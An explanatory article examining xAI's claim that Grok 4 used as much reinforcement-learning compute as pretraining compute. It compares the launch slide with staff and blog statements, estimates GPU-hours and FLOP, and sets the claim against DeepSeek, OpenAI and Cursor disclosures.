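# xAI's claim that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining

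## What did xAI say about Grok 4's training?

Grok 4 is a large language model released on 9 July 2025 by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. During the launch livestream, xAI showed a slide in which the computing power used for reinforcement learning, one stage of training, had grown about tenfold since Grok 3 and now equalled that used for pretraining, the stage that had previously used the most. The slide gave no figures. xAI's staff and its blog post described the training in ways that do not quite match the slide or each other.

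### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute

Developers build a model like Grok 4 in stages. The first, pretraining, has traditionally been by far the largest. In it, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Everything after that is post-training. Some post-training uses worked examples, which The Information, in a column on the Grok 4 launch, called "smart answers to tough questions". Some of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and a reward determines how its parameters change.

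RL requires a way to tell good attempts from bad. This is easy in Go or chess, where the rules determine the result, but it can be extremely hard for a task like designing a fusion reactor, an example The Information gives. For reasoning models, labs have therefore relied mostly on tasks that a computer can check, mainly math problems with known answers and programs that have to pass tests.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes how such training works. One group of chips runs the current model to generate rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. In the paper's mathematics experiments, each batch had 48 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. Each rollout receives a score. A second group of chips then compares that score with the average for the same problem, and adjusts the model towards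 the attempts that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. For example, if a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right attempts then get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before some rescaling. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

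Training compute is the computation used in a model's final training run, excluding experiments and failed runs. It can be measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, or in GPU-hours, the time a run occupies the chips (GPUs), whether or not it keeps them busy. The unit matters for Grok 4 because RL could equal pretraining in GPU-hours and still fall well short of it in FLOP. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. RL equal to pretraining, as xAI claimed for Grok 4, would be about 27 times that share.

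### The slide

xAI showed the slide about two and a half minutes into the launch video. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, reproduces it. The slide is a bar chart of the compute used for recent generations of Grok, with pretraining in white and RL in orange. It shows Grok 4 using as much compute for pretraining as Grok 3 did, and as much for RL as for pretraining. Three days after the launch, Lambert (2025), who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out in *xAI's Grok 4* that the vertical axis has no numbers. He took the slide to mean a tenfold rise in RL compute over the reasoning version of Grok 3, but warned against treating it as precise.

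The bars have no numbers, but they imply that Grok 4's pretraining used as much compute as Grok 3's, and that Grok 4's RL used the same amount again. If RL compute grew tenfold between the two models, Grok 3's RL used a tenth as much compute as its pretraining.

The bars don't show whether xAI started Grok 4 from the same pretrained model as Grok 3 or pretrained a new one with the same amount of compute. Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 was built on "version six of our foundation model", but did not say in the same remark which version Grok 3 was built on. The total compute behind Grok 4 is 2P either way, but only P of it would be new if xAI reused the older model.

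### The spoken and written statements

Three people talked about compute in the opening minutes. The automatic transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025) contains errors, such as "clauses" for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and "oil" for RL. Buntz (2025) reported the main statements without such errors in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*.

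Musk said that training overall had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which made "100 times more training than Grok 2". Tony Wu, a research scientist at xAI, then distinguished between two types of training compute. Wu said that pretraining accounted for the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3, whereas for Grok 4 the company was "putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL".

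Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, then described a series of experiments. He said xAI first scaled up pretraining tenfold, which produced Grok 3. It then found that rewards for verifiable outcomes could train the model to reason and correct its own mistakes. For Grok 4, it asked what would happen if it used all 200,000 GPUs in the enlarged Colossus for RL, with ten times more RL compute than any other model.

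xAI worded the claim more carefully in its blog post of the same day, *Grok 4* (2025), writing that it had used its 200,000-GPU cluster to run RL "at pretraining scale". It said that two things had made this possible: new infrastructure and algorithms, which "increased the compute efficiency of our training by 6x", and a large effort to collect checkable tasks from many fields beyond mathematics and coding. xAI added that the run improved smoothly and took more than ten times the compute that "had been used previously".

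Wu said at the launch that the data effort mattered because each problem has to be challenging and come with a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Such problems become scarcer as the model improves. As in the example of the 16 correct rollouts, the model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves, however many GPUs are available.

"At pretraining scale" is the closest xAI came in the post to stating the equality shown by the bars, but it is a looser claim. It could fairly describe a reinforcement learning run that used the same cluster as pretraining but half as much compute, since the two amounts would be of the same order of magnitude.

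| Statement | What grew | Compared with | By how much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slide | RL compute | Grok 3's RL | about 10 times |
| Musk | training as a whole | Grok 3; Grok 2 | 10 times; 100 times |
| Wu | compute for reasoning and RL | Grok 3 | no figure |
| Ba | RL compute | any other model's RL | 10 times |
| xAI's blog post | compute of "the resulting training run" | what "had been used previously" | over 10 times |

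### What grew tenfold?

The number ten thus has at least three baselines: Grok 3's RL, rivals' RL, and the whole of Grok 3's training. The blog post could go with any of them, because xAI did not write who had used the earlier compute or for what. (One more order of magnitude came up at the launch and concerns no training at all. Musk said that Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several copies of the model work on a question in parallel, uses roughly ten times the inference compute, the computation a finished model spends on answering.)

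Readers therefore interpreted xAI's statements differently. The Information reported that Grok 4's RL used ten times as much computational power as Grok 3's, and Khatri and colleagues cite the same increase. Buntz repeated Ba's comparison with rivals. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies the tenfold figure to training the new model compared with "training the previous version", and doesn't mention RL.

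xAI had mixed its baselines before. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, its researchers said that the model had taken 10 to 15 times more compute than Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). In the written announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the comparison was with "previous state-of-the-art models", and the factor was again ten. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, an assessment of how much the company discloses, that announcement earned zero for training compute. One significant figure and a note on how xAI had measured it would have been enough. Epoch AI, a research group that has estimated the size of Grok 4's training run, calls the company's public statements on the subject "often vague".

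If P is the compute used to pretrain Grok 3, the slide's proportions imply that Grok 3 used another P/10 for RL, for a total of 1.1P. Grok 4 used P for each, for a total of 2P. Total training compute therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8 (2/1.1), far less than ten. The exact amount of RL compute for Grok 3 hardly matters, since the total would only have doubled even if that amount had been zero.

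If pretraining compute stayed at Grok 3's level, P, a tenfold increase in total training compute would have brought Grok 4 to 11P, including 10P of RL. That is a hundred times Grok 3's RL compute and ten times the pretraining compute, so the orange RL portion of the slide would have been much larger than the white pretraining portion. Musk's claim of a hundredfold increase over Grok 2 is also inconsistent with equal RL and pretraining compute. If Grok 3's pretraining used 10 to 15 times as much compute as all of Grok 2's training, then a Grok 4 total of 2P is 20 to 30 times Grok 2's.

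Musk probably got to a hundred by multiplying two tenfold increases in different quantities, pretraining for Grok 3 and RL for Grok 4, and he seems to have been speaking loosely when he used total training as the baseline. The distinction Wu drew immediately afterwards fits that explanation well. Wu and Ba both placed the new compute in RL, and the blog post also presents the scale-up as one of RL. This is evidence against the alternative, that Musk's figure is right and the slide is wrong because Grok 4 had a far bigger pretraining run of its own. The alternative does have some support, since xAI had written in February that it was preparing to train "even larger models" on the 200,000-GPU cluster.

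Ba's comparison with rivals is consistent with the slide, but outsiders had little evidence to check it against. In February, xAI had described Grok 3's RL as being of "unprecedented scale". If that was true, ten times Grok 3's RL compute was at least ten times what any other company had used by then. But OpenAI released o3 in April, and according to Khatri and colleagues it used more than ten times the RL compute of its predecessor, o1. By July, ten times Grok 3's RL compute may no longer have been ten times that of every competitor, and Ba did not say how xAI knew how much compute its competitors had used.

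The best-supported interpretation is that xAI was comparing Grok 4's RL compute with Grok 3's RL compute. This matches the slide and Wu's remarks, and it is the most natural way to read the blog post, where the sentence about compute ends a paragraph on RL.

The sixfold gain in efficiency complicates even this. A gain in compute efficiency means getting the same improvement in the model from less computation or less chip time. Khatri and colleagues tested one way to do this, in which some chips keep writing rollouts while others update the model. Both groups spend less time waiting, and the model reaches about the same final performance sooner. If xAI counted gains of this kind as extra compute, the tenfold increase would combine a factor of 6 from efficiency with a factor of only 10/6, about 1.7, from additional resources. Grok 4's RL would then have used about P/6, or 17% of pretraining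 compute. That is hard to reconcile with "at pretraining scale", or with the level bars, unless xAI drew the bars in the same adjusted units.

The post's wording suggests that the sixfold efficiency gain is separate from the tenfold increase in compute. xAI lists the gain among the things that made the run possible, then says the run trained on more compute. On that reading, Grok 4's RL was worth about sixty times Grok 3's RL at the old efficiency. But xAI credited the gain partly to infrastructure, and better infrastructure can get more operations from each GPU-hour. If it did, a tenfold increase in GPU-hours would be a more than tenfold increase in FLOP. xAI did not say whether it had counted GPU-hours or FLOP.

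## How much reinforcement learning compute could Grok 4 have used?

If the slide compares GPU-hours, Grok 4's RL probably took about 200 million GPU-hours and between 6 × 10²⁵ and 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fifth to a third of the FLOP used in its pretraining, because RL uses a much smaller share of a chip's arithmetic speed. Matching pretraining in FLOP would have taken all 200,000 of xAI's GPUs nearly the whole time between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4, or longer. These are rough estimates based on assumed training times and utilisation, not data from xAI.

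### Why RL uses chips less fully

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database. Pretraining can reach this level because the text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Each time a chip reads one of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from memory, it can use that weight for thousands of tokens.

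The model has to write each rollout one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips read the model's weights from memory again, along with a cache of intermediate results for the earlier tokens. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies these memory reads as the main limit on the speed of rollouts.

Nvidia's H100, the main chip in Colossus, can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it can do roughly 300 operations for each byte it reads. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A chip working on a single rollout would therefore do one operation per byte, or about 0.3% of its peak. Working on hundreds of rollouts together lets the chip use each weight it reads for all of them. But each rollout has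 its own cache, which grows with every token, and the caches limit how many rollouts fit in memory.

This is worse for larger models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640. A model with a trillion weights would need 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, plus memory for caches. Developers have to split such a model across servers, and the links between servers are slower than those inside one. Pretraining also involves splitting models, but the chips have much more arithmetic to do while the data is in transit.

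Newer Nvidia systems ease the problem by joining 72 chips so closely that they work like one very large server. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports about 30,000 of these chips at Colossus, beside roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s. But that count is from September, two months after Grok 4's launch, and it is unclear whether any of them were used for its RL.

Chips with short rollouts also sit idle if the next update has to wait for the whole batch. In the *RollPacker* (2025) tests, three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

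Adding chips doesn't speed up RL much, because the model still has to generate a long rollout one token at a time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that doubling the GPUs for rollouts made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster overall. In one test in *RL in the Wild* (2025), the rollouts for a search task took longer on 128 GPUs (586 seconds) than on 64 (492 seconds). xAI's cluster was more than a thousand times larger than either. xAI must have dealt with some of these problems to run RL there, perhaps by letting rollouts and updates overlap, as in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues.

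### From GPU-hours to FLOP

The slide shows the same pretraining compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, so an estimate can start from Grok 3. Tom's Hardware inferred that xAI had pretrained it on 100,000 H100s. If the run lasted 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Two other figures fit this estimate reasonably well. The run would have taken 216 million GPU-hours, close to the reported figure of around 200 million in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025). The total is also about ten times the 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 2, which matches the factor Musk gave for pretraining. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is higher, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 15 times Grok 2's compute. That is the top of the range xAI's researchers gave at the launch.

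The same 216 million GPU-hours would yield far fewer FLOP in RL. The difference depends mostly on how the time is split between rollouts and updates. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the model trains once on each token it generates, updates account for three quarters of the FLOP in RL.

Updates account for a much smaller share of the time than of the operations. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. Suppose rollouts take 85% of the time and updates run at the same 40% utilisation as pretraining. Updates then contribute 6 percentage points to overall utilisation (15% of 40), and rollouts, with a third as many operations, contribute 2. Overall utilisation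 is therefore 8%, a fifth of the level in pretraining. It would be 2.5 times lower than in pretraining if rollouts took 70% of the time, and 7.5 times lower if they took 90%.

Those measurements come from systems in which each update waits for its rollouts to finish, so xAI may well have done better. Utilisation three to five times lower than in pretraining seems a reasonable central range. The table shows what that would mean for Grok 4. Its first row covers the case in which RL uses chips as fully as pretraining.

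| RL utilisation | FLOP from 216 million GPU-hours | Share of pretraining FLOP | Days on 200,000 GPUs for parity in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% (same as pretraining) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100% | 45 |
| 13% (3 times lower) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 33% | 135 |
| 10% (4 times lower) | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 180 |
| 8% (5 times lower) | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 225 |

The prices xAI charges developers give a cruder estimate of the same ratio. The company charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for both Grok 3 and Grok 4. Processing input resembles pretraining, because the model handles many tokens at once, and generating output resembles a rollout. Both need about the same arithmetic per token, so if prices follow the chip time used, generating output uses the chips about five times less efficiently, which would suggest the table's last row.

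I don't think the price ratio can carry much weight, though.

 xAI sets its prices to compete and to make money, and many other providers also charge five times as much for output. A chatbot has to answer quickly, whereas an RL run can group more rollouts together and use the chips better. The ratio also applies only to rollouts. If rollouts run at 8% utilisation and updates at 40%, RL as a whole reaches 20%, and Grok 4's RL would come to half of its pretraining FLOP.

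Other analysts' assumptions about utilisation vary about as widely. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the training costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL, but its appendix gives the RL range as 1–10%. At the geometric midpoints, RL utilisation is 2.3 times lower than pretraining utilisation with the first RL range and about 7 times lower with the second. Applying these ratios to Grok 4 gives between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for RL.

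Utilisation for one actual model, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, works out at 20%, near the favourable end of the range. Its reasoning training used about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly 10²³ FLOP, according to The Decoder. But reasoning training can include training on worked examples, which uses chips about as efficiently as pretraining does, and the FLOP figure may itself rest on an assumed utilisation.

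### Did xAI have enough chips?

xAI could easily have used as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Matching the 216 million GPU-hours from 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days would take 200,000 GPUs only 45 days, and 142 days passed between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4. The full cluster could supply about 680 million GPU-hours in that time, so reinforcement learning would have needed just under a third, leaving the rest for experiments, serving users and other models. xAI may also have started reinforcement learning before Grok 3 launched, since it had finished pretraining Grok 3 in early January, according to *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*.

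Parity in FLOP would have been much harder to achieve in the time available. Even if RL's utilisation was only three times lower than pretraining's, RL would have needed the whole cluster for 135 of the 142 days. With half the cluster for the entire period, xAI could have reached parity only if RL's utilisation was within a factor of about 1.6 of pretraining's. The sixfold efficiency gain xAI reported might have made up some of the difference in utilisation, but only to the extent that it came from infrastructure rather than algorithms. The slide therefore makes much more sense as a comparison of GPU-hours.

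The same arithmetic is evidence against taking literally Musk's remark that training as a whole had grown tenfold since Grok 3. Ten times the GPU-hours of Grok 3's pretraining would have taken 200,000 GPUs about 450 days.

### Epoch AI's estimates

The most detailed public estimate for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which puts the model's training at 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The cost and energy follow from the hours, with the cost assuming a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. Epoch derived the hours from what it knew of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up. Epoch based both largely on xAI's public statements, so the estimate can't serve as evidence that those statements are true.

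Epoch's estimate does not clearly support parity between RL and pretraining compute. Its summary of the method has no separate figure for RL. If Grok 3's pretraining took about 200 million GPU-hours, as Buntz reported, and Grok 4's took the same, only about 46 million of the GPU-hours in Epoch's estimate would be left for RL. Parity in GPU-hours would require a total of about 400 million.

Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 246 million H100-hours. The H100s would have had to run at about 57% of their 16-bit peak, above the typical range of 30–50%. If half of the hours had gone to RL, average utilisation would probably have been closer to 25%, and the total about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

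xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. The implied utilisation would then be a more ordinary 29%, and an even split between pretraining and RL would be plausible. But that split would leave only 123 million GPU-hours for pretraining, far fewer than the 200 million reported for Grok 3.

Subtracting Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) from its estimate for Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) does not give a reliable estimate of Grok 4's RL compute. The difference is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 9% of pretraining, but the Grok 4 figure is rounded, and even the estimates that Epoch labels "confident" can be off by a factor of three in either direction. Epoch's database also has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, so the Grok 4 total may not include all of the RL.

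Better estimates would require data from xAI. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted that xAI had not published a model card, a document that describes a model and its testing, when Grok 4 came out. xAI has since published a summary of training content under the EU's AI Act, but it covers Grok 4.5, and *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* describes it as the company's first. The summary reports the sources and approximate size of the training data, which would not show how xAI divided its compute between pretraining and RL.

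## How did analysts receive the claim, and was it a first?

Some commentators repeated the claim of parity as fact, while others reported only the tenfold rise in RL compute or warned against reading the slide closely. xAI appears to have been the first leading lab to say that a language model's RL had used as much compute as its pretraining. It is unknown whether xAI was the first to reach parity, because its main competitors have kept their figures private.

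### How literally readers took the slide

TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show from the day after the launch, states as fact that xAI spent equally on pretraining and RL, and calls this "a first in the industry". Towards AI's *TAI #161*, a newsletter issue on the launch, attributes the claim to xAI and treats it as a "clear signal" that RL had become a dominant factor in building the best models. TBPN Digest refers to spending rather than compute. Spending follows GPU-hours more closely than FLOP, so this wording happens to favour the GPU-hours version of the claim, which xAI's cluster could most easily have met.

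People who accepted the compute claim could still doubt how good the model was. TBPN Digest took Grok 4's perfect score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, as a sign that the questions had got into its training data. Lambert noted that Grok 4 ranked in the middle of an early crowdsourced leaderboard run by Yupp, far lower than its benchmark scores suggested. He found the same in his own tests and called the model "a bit benchmaxxed and overcooked", meaning that xAI had tuned it too closely to benchmarks. None of this is strong evidence of how much RL xAI did, because a very large run on problems with checkable answers could well produce a model that excels at exam questions and disappoints in everyday use, but so could a smaller run on problems chosen to resemble the tests.

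The Information led with the tenfold rise over Grok 3 and took it as further evidence that labs were making more of their progress in post-training. *Special edition* (2025), from another newsletter, The Memo, emphasizes that xAI prioritized RL over a large increase in pretraining. Neither conclusion requires that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

Lambert warned about the unlabelled axis mainly because of what people might infer from the slide. If RL compute had already caught up with pretraining and Grok 4 was only somewhat better than its rivals, people might conclude that RL was nearing its limits. Lambert rejected that conclusion even if the two bars really were equal. He pointed to Grok 4's benchmark results, the speed at which labs were releasing better models, and the staff and compute that all the leading labs were committing to RL. He also saw no sign that gains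 from RL were close to levelling off. He thought there had been such a sign for pretraining in February 2025, when OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 showed that making models bigger was not enough on its own in the short term. His arguments are reasons to think RL was still improving models in July 2025, but they don't bear on whether xAI drew the bars correctly.

Nobody can read an amount of compute off xAI's slide, but two bars on the same axis still show a ratio if the axis is linear and starts at zero. The chart therefore supports more than the stricter reading, which is that xAI only did more RL than before. The rough equality matters because a lab that uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining can multiply its RL by ten with a small increase in total compute, which is no longer possible at parity. A stronger reason for caution than the missing numbers is that xAI made the slide for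 a launch event, and a designer might have drawn the bars level even if RL had used only two thirds as much compute as pretraining.

### RL's share before Grok 4

Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported an even smaller share for post-training. Of the 2.788 million GPU-hours listed in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about 2.66 million went to pretraining, 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 to post-training, which is 0.2% of the pretraining figure. The 5,000 hours probably understate the RL behind V3, though, because DeepSeek also trained V3 on material from its R1 series of reasoning models, and the total does not seem to include the RL that produced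 those models.

Khatri and colleagues report a much larger share for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model: its RL compute was 3.75% of pretraining compute. That figure is a ratio of GPU-hours, since it matches R1-Zero's RL hours divided by V3's 2.66 million pretraining hours. If DeepSeek's chip utilization during RL was a third to a fifth of what it was during pretraining, the share in FLOP was only about 1%.

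Epoch AI's estimate that RL used about 1–10% as much compute as pretraining in early 2025 allows a rough check of xAI's slide. If Grok 3 was in that range, and Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute with the same amount of pretraining, then Grok 4's RL compute was 10–100% of its pretraining compute. The two would be equal only if Grok 3 was at the top of the range, which would fit xAI's description of Grok 3's RL as unprecedented in scale. If Grok 3 was lower in the range, the tenfold increase could be accurate even though the claim of parity was far off.

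A month before the launch, Patel and Kourabi (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the labs generally spent little on RL, especially compared with pretraining. They asked what prevents RL compute from matching and exceeding pretraining compute, and included a chart by Dan Roberts of OpenAI in which RL outgrows pretraining, captioned "Where the labs want to go". By showing equal bars for RL and pretraining, xAI claimed to have reached a point that an OpenAI researcher had presented as a goal.

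One obstacle was the supply of problems. According to Patel and Kourabi, Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers in one stage of RL. The team wanted each question to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still solvable. Finding such questions takes a lot of filtering and many trial runs of the model, and labs were also paying people with science doctorates to write them. This makes xAI's emphasis on its data effort more believable.

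OpenAI had already disclosed that RL compute rose tenfold from o1 to o3, but not the amounts, so the rise could have taken RL from 0.1% of pretraining compute to 1%, or from 10% to 100%. Ord points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so xAI's unlabelled slide had a precedent. The slide was new in showing RL and pretraining compute on the same chart.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic after July 2025

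OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In Epoch's hypothetical example, a lab using the old approach might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With newer reasoning techniques, it could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The ratio of post-training to pretraining spending would rise from 1% to 10% only because pretraining spending fell.

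The choice of base model can therefore change the ratio of RL to pretraining compute as much as the amount of RL does. SemiAnalysis later reported that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, OpenAI's pretraining compute stayed the same across those models while its RL compute grew.

Ord's figures allow a rough guess at GPT-5's ratio of RL to pretraining compute. To illustrate how little compute early RL used, he supposes that it added 1% to o1's pretraining compute and 10% to o3's. He also thinks GPT-5 may have had about ten times as much RL as o3, because o3 needs around three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of programming and science. Together, these figures would put GPT-5 at parity. But Ord offers the 1% and 10% only as an example, and OpenAI could have made GPT-5 use fewer tokens through better data or methods instead of more RL.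 In October 2025, he judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were "probably not far off".

Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 was 10–200% of pretraining compute. The lower part of that range is somewhat more plausible if, as Epoch AI thinks, OpenAI was short of time, of compute for experiments and perhaps of good post-training data, and scaled post-training as far as those limits allowed.

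Epoch also cites an estimate that labs can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. A lab that began at 1% of pretraining in September 2024 and kept that pace would have reached parity in May 2025. Patel and Kourabi still found RL spending small in June, so most labs must have moved more slowly or started lower. Even so, at anything close to that rate, several labs would have reached parity within months of each other, and they could easily have announced it in a different order.

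### What DeepSeek and Cursor have disclosed

DeepSeek is unusual in having given a figure. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a model from December 2025, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek doesn't define that cost, though its earlier reports counted GPU-hours and converted them to dollars. The figure covers all of post-training. DeepSeek first used RL to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then used those models to generate training data for the final model, and finished with another round of RL. It doesn't say whether the 10% includes the specialists' training.

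DeepSeek trained the base model itself. If "pretraining cost" means the 2.66 million GPU-hours for V3, post-training took at least 10% of that, or 266,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times V3's 5,000. Parity would imply 216 million GPU-hours for Grok 4, about 800 times as many. Even so, DeepSeek considered 10% high enough to advertise five months after Grok 4's launch. DeepSeek also lists too little post-training compute as one of three reasons why open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gives no figures for the closed models, so this is not independent evidence that xAI or anyone else had reached parity.

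The next claim of parity came from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. In February 2026, Cursor announced its model Composer 1.5 as the result of "scaling RL over 20x". According to Digital Applied, a digital agency that summarised the announcement, Cursor used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model. If most of that post-training was RL and the total was only just above parity, RL for the previous version, Composer 1, would have used about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

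Composer 1.5 and Composer 1 share a base model, and Cursor had avoided saying whose it was. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, someone directly asked a Cursor researcher whether Composer was built on an existing open model, and the researcher answered only that the company's main focus was RL. If another developer had trained the base model, Cursor's comparison would depend on that developer's pretraining figures or an estimate of them.

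Cursor was more open about Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that a launch graphic attributed about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's own training. Cursor would then have used about 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base model.

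That 85% includes continued pretraining as well as RL for Composer 2.5. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor trained that earlier model the same way, first with more pretraining, mostly on code, and then with RL. RL would still have used more compute than Moonshot's and Cursor's pretraining combined if Cursor's continued pretraining took less than 35% of the total.

| Model | What the developer counted | Relative to pretraining | Unit | Base model |
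| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | post-training | 0.2% | GPU-hours | its own |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | RL | 3.75% | GPU-hours | its own |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | RL | about 100% | not stated | its own |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | post-training | over 10% | "cost" | its own |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | post-training | over 100% | not stated | not disclosed |
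| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | continued pretraining and RL | about 570% | not stated | Moonshot's |

Cursor reached these ratios with far less compute than xAI. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens (DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3), pretraining took about 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1–2% of the estimate for Grok 3. Cursor's additional training would then total 1.6 to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than even the low estimate for Grok 4's RL.

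Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with xAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the baseline is Composer 2.5, that would be 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly as much as Grok 3's pretraining. The announcement doesn't give the split between pretraining and RL.

### First to announce, or first to arrive?

The case that xAI's claim was a first is strongest if that means the first public claim of equal RL and pretraining compute by a lab that had pretrained a frontier model itself. The RL compute shares that DeepSeek published before July 2025 were 4% or less, and OpenAI had disclosed that its RL compute grew but not what share it made up. The claim to be first also has to be limited to language models, because Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by RL.

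It is much harder to argue that no other lab had reached parity by then. Any lab may have had unreleased models with more RL than its public ones. xAI also had reason to publicize its RL compute, because it had a 200,000-GPU cluster to show off and was trying to catch up with better-known competitors. A lab that was ahead in RL had good reason not to tell others how much compute it was using. Silence from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that they were behind.

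Being first to reach this ratio is also an odd distinction, because a lab can reach parity by choosing a smaller base model, as Cursor's results suggest. xAI's claim stands out more for the size of the run. Even a tenth of the GPU-hours that parity implies would be about 200 times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and 150 times what Nvidia reported for the reasoning training of Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

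## What does parity imply for further progress?

Once RL takes as many GPU-hours as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. When RL was a small part of training, the same increase added very little to the total cost. RL compute therefore can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, even if Grok 4's real share was well below what xAI's slide showed. How much this slows AI progress is much less certain. There is little public evidence on how much RL improves models at large scale, and improvement on benchmarks had not slowed by November 2026.

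### What did the extra RL buy?

Grok 4's results were strong for July 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from more than 100 disciplines, it scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. OpenAI's o3 scored 24.9% with tools. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly double Claude Opus 4's 8.6%. The exam scores came from xAI's own testing, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI leaderboards, confirmed the ARC-AGI-2 score by testing Grok 4 on puzzles that xAI had no access to.

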